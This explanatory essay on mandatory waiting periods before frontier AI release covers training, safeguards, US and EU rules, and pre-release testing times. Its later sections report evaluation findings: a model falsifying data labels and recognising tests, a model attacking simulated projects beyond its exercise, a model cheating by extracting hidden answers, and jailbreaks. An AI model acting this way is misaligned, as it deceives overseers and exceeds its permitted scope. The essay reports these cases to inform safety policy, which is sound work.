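# Mandatory waiting periods between finishing a frontier AI model and releasing it

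## From finished model to public release

A mandatory waiting period would bar an AI developer from releasing a finished frontier model for a set number of days, whatever tests showed. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which both came out in September 2026. People keep finding faults in these models after release, including ways around the safeguards, misbehavior that testers had not seen, and abilities that nobody had measured. If a few more weeks of testing would have revealed these faults, a mandatory wait would give the developer a chance to fix them before outsiders could exploit them. The drawbacks are that the public would wait longer for a useful product and a powerful model would stay inside one company for longer.

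Whether that is a good exchange depends on how a model gets from training to release, a process untidier than the word "finished" suggests.

### The steps between training and release

Developers train a model in two main phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection of web pages, other datasets and material generated by earlier models. This produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant by training it further on good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks that it attempts repeatedly for a score (reinforcement learning).

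During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular moments. Anthropic calls them snapshots in the system card, or safety report, that it published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version of the model with no safeguards, which it used for some of its analyses of catastrophic risk.

The developer then builds safeguards around the weights. The most important here is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks dangerous requests or answers. *Behold Mythos!* explains that classifiers in Claude Fable 5 flag prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects, which then get either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor describes two products with identical weights: Claude Fable 5.1,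 which is for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. The public therefore gets a combination of weights and classifiers, and a developer can change its behavior considerably without changing the weights.

Testing runs alongside all of this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and during staff use, simulated deployment, and adversarial audits. Much of the adversarial work is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or get past its safeguards. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. An ordinary jailbreak may work for only a single task, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behavior. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company retried jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing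 and ran automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra before releasing it.

External evaluators, who work outside the developer, do some of the testing. The best known are METR, a nonprofit that measures how much models can do on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deception; and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They may have a few days to several weeks with a model, and may test a version trained not to give harmful answers, a version without that training, or both.

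By this time the developer's staff are often using the model for their work. This internal deployment can begin long before the public hears of the model. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely within the company on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend). This was Anthropic's first such review, and it held one because it worried that the model might damage internal systems. OpenAI now has an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives the reason for checking models this early rather than just before release: in the meantime, staff can misuse a model, the model can misbehave on company systems, and thieves can steal its weights.

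Release may come in stages. Mythos Preview was at the time available only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. Public release means the general public can use the model through an app, a developer interface or downloadable weights. Nobody can recall a model released as downloadable weights, known as an open-weight model. A developer that finds a fault in a hosted model can patch it the same day, but a patch will not reach copies on other people's machines, so the case for testing thoroughly before release is stronger for open-weight models.

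### Why "finished" is not a date

A checkpoint from the middle of post-training may behave quite differently from the released model. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had sometimes complied with requests such as planning terrorist attacks when given certain instructions, and that several rounds of further training had largely fixed this. An evaluator testing an early version would have reported a serious fault that almost no customer would ever see. A more worrying error would be to miss a fault because a late round of training can introduce it after testing ends.

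Training can also move backward. Anthropic's alignment researchers have described a procedure in which a developer who sees a sign of misalignment identifies the likely cause, rewinds the fine-tuning (the later, more targeted training) as far as necessary, and tries again, repeating this until the model looks sound. A model that seemed finished can therefore return to training within days. This is the right approach for safety, but it is awkward for a law that counts days from completion.

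OpenAI's o1 model is an older example of how developers handle the gap. The company tested a near-final checkpoint, continued post-training, and then released a version that was better at following instructions and formats. According to the *Scope of testing* section of the o1 system card, OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied because the changes were incremental and the base model was the same. That may well have been correct, but OpenAI was judging its own product. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which its author compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, warns that evaluators' checkpoints could differ meaningfully from what the public gets.

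Developers finalize safeguards even later than weights, and safeguards can keep changing after release. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1, it was still working on its classifiers and accepted that they would block some harmless requests until it had improved them. Anthropic (2026) revised the system card for the earlier Claude Fable 5 after publication to note that some of its contents concerned a "prior version of these safeguards".

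### Three choices in writing the rule

Anyone drafting a waiting period has to settle how long it lasts, what it blocks and when its clock starts.

Most of the attention goes to the length of the waiting period, for which 14, 30 and 90 days are convenient reference points. A short wait may change nothing if the developer would have spent that time testing anyway. A longer wait gives more time to find problems, but it also further delays a product that may have none.

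What the wait blocks matters at least as much. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a waiting period could apply to any of them. If it blocks only public release, the developer's staff can keep using the model, including to build its successor. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows internal deployment and development, because the delay otherwise widens the gap between what a company has and what the public knows about. Blocking internal deployment closes that gap but takes away one of the developer's better ways of finding faults. Blocking further training could also stop the work that would repair the model. The same essay does not count access for a few selected organizations as public deployment, so a law with that definition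 would allow a release like Mythos Preview's on the first day of the wait.

A rule must also specify when the waiting period starts. It could start at the first checkpoint that anyone can usefully test, but this favors developers and is easy to game, since they could register a rough version early and keep working on the model during the wait. Starting at the final checkpoint ensures that the full period applies to the model people will actually use, but every late correction to the weights then restarts the period. The compromise is to start at the first checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the released one. Somebody then has to decide what counts as similar, and the o1 case suggests that the developer will decide unless the rule defines the term.

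### A wait is not a test

Three other arrangements also slow a model down, and people often run them together with a waiting period.

A review window is a period when outsiders may test a model before release, whether or not they have the power to block the release. It can be part of a waiting period, and a waiting period without one may do little more than leave the model sitting on a server. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this kind of testing time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks.

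Under a release standard, the developer may release a model once it passes set tests, however long that takes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a similar reason, with no fixed waiting period. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

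A release standard can hold back a bad model indefinitely, but only for faults that its tests can detect, and someone has to decide what "sufficiently" means. A fixed wait requires no agreement about tests and leaves a hurried developer nothing to dispute. However, under a 30-day wait, a developer could release a model with a known, unrepaired fault on day 31 unless another rule prevented it. A legislature could adopt both a release standard and a fixed wait.

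A halt to development stops training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and a hold on the company's largest training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the following month, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Companies treat stopping a release and stopping development as separate commitments. Of the twelve corporate safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six do both. Amazon's policy covers only deployment, and NVIDIA's covers only development.

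### Judging a case

Many faults have been found after release, but a fault is an argument for waiting only if a wait would have helped with it. That depends on the answers to four questions.

1. How soon after release did the problem surface? A fault that users found on the second day looks like a better candidate for a short wait than one that took a year, though a quick discovery may only reflect how many people were looking.
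2. Was it already in the finished model? Some faults arrive afterwards, with an update or a change to the safeguards, and no delay before release could have revealed them.
3. Did finding it take mass use, or only more testing? The line is not always sharp. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company recounts how limited use by its own staff exposed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, after which it paused access and built new evaluations. A few people doing real work were enough.
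4. Would a wait of 14, 30 or 90 days have exposed it? The answer depends on the other three, and on who would be testing the model during the wait.

The answers can depend on when the waiting period starts. In a hypothetical example, the developer of a model called Heron saves the first checkpoint that works as an assistant on March 1. External evaluators receive a near-final checkpoint on March 15. Training ends on April 5, the developer makes its last adjustment to the safety classifier on April 12, and Heron is released to the public on April 15. On April 25, a user posts a universal jailbreak.

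Had a waiting period been in force, the earliest lawful release would have been as follows, with the delay beyond April 15 in brackets.

| Clock starts at | 14-day wait | 30-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint, March 1 | April 15 (none) | April 15 (none) | May 30 (45 days) |
| "Sufficiently similar" checkpoint, March 15 | April 15 (none) | April 15 (none) | June 13 (59 days) |
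| Final checkpoint, April 5 | April 19 (4 days) | May 5 (20 days) | July 4 (80 days) |
| Final checkpoint and classifier, April 12 | April 26 (11 days) | May 12 (27 days) | July 11 (87 days) |

The jailbreak surfaced ten days after the April 15 release. If testers during a waiting period had searched as productively as the public did, they would have needed ten days beyond April 15 to find it. A 30-day wait from the final checkpoint would then have exposed the jailbreak with ten days to spare. A 30-day wait from March 15 would have ended before the launch date and added no testing, so it would not have exposed the jailbreak before release. Under the less generous assumption that a small group of testers works at a tenth of the public's pace, they would have needed 100 days beyond April 15, and no wait in the table is long enough.

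The answer to the second question also depends on when the weakness arose. If the jailbreak exploits something that was in the weights by mid-March, the evaluators had a month to find it. If it exploits a gap that the developer opened on April 12 while adjusting the classifier, that gap was not in the model that was "finished" on April 5, and testing in March could not have found it.

The developer must also fix the jailbreak once testers find it, and a 30-day wait that runs from the final checkpoint would reward the shallower repair. Suppose testers find it on April 25. If the developer repairs the weights that same day, that creates a new final checkpoint, and it cannot release Heron before May 25. If it patches only the classifier, it can still release Heron on May 5.

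## Rules and proposals for a wait before release

No American or European law requires a developer to hold a finished model for a set number of days before releasing it. Existing measures and proposals include review windows, voluntary agreements and bills that would require a model to pass an evaluation first. The two best-known cases are President Trump's executive order of June 2026 and a plan that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published the following month. Both would give reviewers at most 30 days, and neither sets a minimum wait for developers. Some of these measures can look like waiting periods because the 30-day figure recurs.

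### The executive order and its 30 days

Executive Order 14409 grew out of alarm over the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that an early draft called on developers to give the government access to certain models up to 90 days before release. AI companies wanted 14 days. Trump called off a signing on May 21, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". On June 2 he privately signed a version with a 30-day window.

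The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how capable models are in cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before passing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

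The order's terms would be unusual for a waiting period. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer could comply by giving officials two days with a model. The period is counted back from the planned release, regardless of when the model was finished, and the order does not require a second review if the weights change in the meantime. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the delay to the open market can therefore exceed 30 days. The order also considers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen.

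The order also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release. Under Section 3(c), it cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt to create one without that authority.

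### A voluntary framework that works like a license

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used an existing power to impose export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which removed them from public use. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI did not want this to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

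Commentators quickly called this licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, described the order as a de facto involuntary licensing or preapproval regime. Three days later, Lee (2026) used almost the same words in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Adam Conner made the fullest argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner reasons that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, which is what a licensing authority does. OpenAI agreed to the request, but the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so the agreement is poor evidence that OpenAI felt free to refuse.

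The framework should settle the matter, but hardly anyone can read it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House said on August 3 that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a guest article for Lawfare, repeated the licensing charge, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

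I̶t seems fair to say that the label describes what happened to GPT-5.6 better than the order's own wording does.

It is weaker as a description of a standing system because it rests on two episodes from one summer. Conner's larger worry is the administration's discretion. In one of his hypotheticals, the administration names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. He wants Congress to write a statute instead, with a temporary power to restrict a model, mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

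OpenAI also could not have known in June how long it would have to wait. Clearance took 12 days, but no published rule would have let anyone predict that.

On September 29 the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", together with an industry accord. The vice president presented this as working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement among six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. External safety auditors are due by the end of December, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI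 Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These commitments concern how companies run themselves and don't restrict when they release a model, although an auditor might one day object to a rushed release.

### What the developers want

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outsiders to examine frontier models before release, but they disagree about who should be able to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

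In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organization that regulates American brokers under federal oversight. Benchmark scores would determine which models count as frontier models, regardless of their origin or whether their weights are open. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the US market.

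So the plan begins as a review window and may become a release standard. Neither stage imposes a waiting period, because a model that passed on the fifth day could be released on the sixth. Hassabis also expects some faults to get through, since developers would work with the body on critical vulnerabilities that emerge after release. That approach is reasonable for hosted models but offers much less for open-weight ones, which the plan also covers.

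Hassabis hoped to have the body running "before year-end" (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). By September, OpenAI had said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The planned name is reportedly the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

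OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, proposed a different scheme. The most capable models would have to undergo an evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. A statute would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or other resources, the developer could deploy the model without penalty.

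Khan (2026) criticizes the deadline most sharply, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. She objects that the rule would be least restrictive when CAISI was most overloaded, because the model could be released if CAISI missed the deadline. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

Suppose CAISI has 30 days for each model, an evaluation takes 20 days, there are staff for only one evaluation at a time, and three developers submit models on the same day. CAISI finishes the first model on day 20. By day 30 it is halfway through the second and has not started the third, but under OpenAI's plan the second and third developers may release their models anyway. With a 30-day extension, CAISI could finish the second on day 40 and the third on day 60.

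Khan expects CAISI to find expert staff scarcer than computing power, because AI companies can pay experts far more. She reads a draft House bill as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI. She does credit OpenAI's design with not putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. Other readers were kinder, including Zvi, who wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that OpenAI's document "exceeds expectations a lot", but warned that implementation details matter.

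By contrast, Khan describes Anthropic's plan, from later in June, as a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block a deployment that fails testing or reverse it afterwards. Separately, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Anna Wang have each proposed waits before internal use.

### Europe and the American states

The European Union's code of practice gives the most specific figure for testing time in any of these documents, a minimum of 20 business days. That is about 28 calendar days, close to the American 30, but the two figures measure different things. The 20 days give evaluators time to design, fix, run and interpret an evaluation, and they can do much of that on a near-final checkpoint while training continues. A developer that planned ahead could therefore meet the guideline in full and release its model the day after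 finishing it.

Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 93 of the Act itself lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. China requires companies to go through a government filing process before they offer a model to the public.

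Three American states have passed frontier AI laws, but none requires developers to wait before releasing a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also starts in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

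California comes closest to regulating when a model is released. It requires developers to publish a transparency report on a new frontier model "before, or concurrently with" deploying it, so the report and the model can appear at the same time. The 15-day and 72-hour deadlines start only after something has gone wrong.

OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws by adding the CAISI evaluation, and then to override state rules on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress can override a state law in a day, but CAISI may take years to develop its evaluation methods, so for a time there might be neither state rules nor a federal evaluation.

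### The bills in Congress

Federal legislators have mostly focused on the power to block a model. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Third Way, a center-left think tank, has also argued for mandatory vetting.

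By December there were three more detailed texts, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a full licensing law that would require developers to get approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organizations for testing.

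The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal as well as external deployment, whereas a rule about public release would not cover internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. That would have been June 2028 if Congress had passed it on the day Hashim and colleagues wrote about it.

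### A clock or a test

None of these bills relies on a fixed number of days, which is a little surprising because one has advantages for a legislature.

A fixed 30-day wait is easy to enforce because a judge can check whether 30 days have passed without knowing what a good evaluation of deception looks like. Definitions of danger are much harder to settle, and Khan cites a discouraging precedent. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. A developer's lawyers can argue for months over whether a risk is "severe". A fixed wait is harder to game, though they can still argue about when it started.

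A fixed wait also treats competitors alike. If the number is public and applies to everyone, an official cannot clear a friendly company in a week and keep an unfriendly one waiting for months, which is the abuse Conner fears from the present arrangement. A developer's place in the testing queue doesn't affect its release date either. Under a release standard, the three developers in the CAISI example would release their models on days 20, 40 and 60, even if the models were equally safe. Under a 30-day wait, all three could release on day 30, but the second model would be only half tested and the third not tested at all.

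Supporters of a release standard can reply that a safety rule is not meant to ensure fairness between companies. The public wants to know whether a model is dangerous, and its age is little guide to that. A standard can allow the release of a harmless model after a week and hold a dangerous one for a year. It also rewards developers for fixing problems quickly, because they can release sooner. Under a fixed waiting period, a company that has done its safety work early waits as long as one that has done none. The length of that period is also hard to defend on technical grounds. The cut from 90 days to 30 during the drafting of the executive order looks more like the result of bargaining than an estimate of how long testing takes.

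A standard needs tests, and some of the worst risks have no test that experts accept. Khan gives the examples of loss of control over AI systems and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. She adds that whoever writes a benchmark decides in practice what counts as dangerous, and that the companies being tested have much of the necessary expertise. Hassabis seems to recognize the lack of accepted tests, since he would make the assessment compulsory only after it had been shown to work. He also wants the standards body to eventually write its own private tests, so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.

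A standard is therefore the better choice for dangers that people can already measure, such as the ability to break into a network. A waiting period has the advantage when nobody has thought to test for a danger, because the extra days give somebody a chance to come across what the tests missed. That requires people outside the development team to have access to the model and to be looking.

The table sets out the main rules and proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

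| Rule or proposal | Status | Length | Start of clock | What it holds back | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Up to 30 days | Counts back from planned release to trusted partners | Nothing by law | Nobody under the order, though Commerce has used export controls |
| Hassabis plan, first stage | Proposal, voluntary | Up to 30 days | Counts back from release | Nothing by law | The developer |
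| Hassabis plan, later stage | Proposal | Until the model passes | No fixed clock | Deployment in the US | The standards body, by failing the model |
| OpenAI blueprint | Proposal | A deadline for CAISI, with no number given | Not specified | Public release, until CAISI finishes or runs out of time | The developer |
| EU code of practice | In use by signatories | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Start of the evaluation | Nothing | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
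| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | California in force, New York and Illinois from 2027 | None | None | Nothing | The developer |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Until the model meets the standards | No fixed clock | Internal and external deployment | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Until approval | No fixed clock | Release | The new regulator |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | None fixed | No fixed clock | Models that the government judges dangerous | The government |

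## How long models are tested before release, and what the tests have stopped

Outside evaluators now usually get three days to three weeks to test a model before its release, and the version they test often differs from the one the public receives. They still sometimes find faults that the developer then fixes. One developer abandoned a launch, but because of its own tests rather than those of outside evaluators.

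### From months to days

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its launch. Red teamers received successive snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch on May 13, and kept working until late June. Both figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Michael Chen's list of published testing times. The figures cover entire testing campaigns, so any one tester may have had the model for much less time.

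In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. She wrote that testers had six months with GPT-4, while some testers of the forthcoming o3 model had less than a week. One GPT-4 tester recalled that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

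If that recollection about GPT-4 is accurate, a wait of 14 or 30 days would have been too short for at least one discovery, but 90 days would have been long enough. But it is one anonymous person's memory of a model from 2022, when few people had any practice in testing such systems. Automated tests might now do the same work in a day or two.

The published figures support part of the newspaper's account. METR had GPT-4.5 for seven days before its release in February 2025 and described the resulting evaluations as preliminary. It had longer with o3 and the smaller o4-mini, 15 days according to OpenAI's system card and three weeks according to METR's report, perhaps because the two figures cover different stages of the work. So only some of o3's testers were very short of time.

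### The documented times

The table shows separately how long before public release an evaluator first had access to the model and how long it spent testing. The figures up to April 2026 are from Chen's list. The later ones are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks.

| Model and release | Evaluator | First access to release | Time testing | Notes |
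|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days | |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Unknown | Up to 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Unknown | Mostly one week | |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Unknown | 15 days or three weeks | Two published figures |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks | Preliminary results six days before release |
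| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | 7 days | Less than a week | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 15 days | Two weeks | Preliminary findings after 10 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | At least 11 days | 8 days | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Unknown | 3 working days | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | 12 days | Less than 12 days | Two checkpoints, no formal assessment |
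| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Unknown | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | Unknown | 3 days | Near-final version |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 22 days | 18 days to final report | Updated versions after 11 days |

The European code of practice treats 20 business days as a minimum for most evaluations. Only METR's access to GPT-5 lasted that long, and METR's work took about 15 of those days. CAISI had a week each to test Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the week for Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red teaming.

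These numbers cover different evaluators doing different work, and they don't show a steady decline. AISI's testing time fell from eight days with Opus 4.5 to three working days with Opus 4.6, while SecureBio's rose from eight days with GPT-5.5 to 18 with GPT-6.2 Astra. METR's times rose to three weeks in 2025 and then fell to two.

The version of a model that an evaluator receives can matter as much as the number of days it has for testing. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before release, but OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates on November 6, so SecureBio had 11 days with something close to the final product. Developers can provide better versions for testing. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released in preview in June, and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. METR's report does not include the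 length of the testing.

A developer can delay a launch without giving outside testers more time. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it was slowing work on GPT-6 Astra, and it released the model 27 days later. Apollo tested a near-final version for three days and could run it at high volume on only two of them. That version may not have existed for most of the 27 days. A mandatory 30-day wait counted from the final checkpoint could have given Apollo ten times as long, but only if the law also required OpenAI to give Apollo access.

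The order in which agencies test also affects how much time each one gets. In September 2026 the US government asked AI companies to let American agencies test new models before Britain's AISI. If the launch date doesn't change, AISI loses a day of testing for every day the Americans test alone. A fixed waiting period could leave enough time for both countries to test, which a company in a hurry has little reason to provide.

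### What evaluators would do with more time

Several testers told Axios they were getting far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) adds that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer limits how fast they can use it, so they reach the cap before they can run large or thorough evaluations. Testers may therefore get much less done than the length of their access suggests.

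When a developer lifts the cap, evaluators can collect a lot of data quickly. Apollo ran six test scenarios on GPT-6 Astra in three days. One was a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, in which the model could falsify data labels. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of a further 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate labels would do.

Interpreting the results was harder. When Astra used its maximum reasoning effort, its reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing window, the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Longer access would have solved the time problem, but it would have helped with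 the awareness only if Apollo had used the time to build scenarios that Astra was less likely to recognize as tests.

Apollo had faced a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26, and the model launched on February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time" to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. This is probably the clearest documented case of the public missing out on a safety finding because testers had too little time.

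AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra also left open a question that more time could have answered. AISI gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra could not reach any real software projects, but it sometimes attacked simulated ones outside the exercise, for example by inventing identities and offering malicious code to the projects' developers. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they explicitly banned using it.

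It was unclear whether Astra behaved this way only because it had recognized the simulation, which would make the result much weaker evidence about its conduct in the real world. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the system card on launch day. This case is a good candidate for a modest wait, since the evaluators had already found the behavior and begun testing this explanation for it.

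More testing time would not so easily fix the problems METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) when it discarded those attempts. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

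A larger set of tasks would presumably narrow that range but take a long time to build. Less than a year earlier, METR had put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to the copy of its report in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. Tests need longer tasks as models become able to complete them, which is a reason to expect that a fixed wait of 14 or 30 days would cover less of the necessary testing with each generation. An evaluator could reduce this problem by preparing its tests before the model arrives.

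Money also limits testing. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. Buying the details of one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. An extra month of mandatory waiting would not help an evaluator find these flaws if it cannot afford to buy them.

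METR also thinks that conventional testing before release can't settle some questions. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's faults were fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported them. If a later model shows fewer faults, it might be better behaved, or training might have taught it to evade the monitoring. METR says that telling these apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A 90-day wait would not provide that if testers could access only the finished model.

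Some evaluators would rather have time to test models earlier. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote in a post that Axios quoted that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expects a capable, misaligned model to do damage during training or internal tests. METR makes a similar argument for checking models before internal use, contrasting them with cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer.

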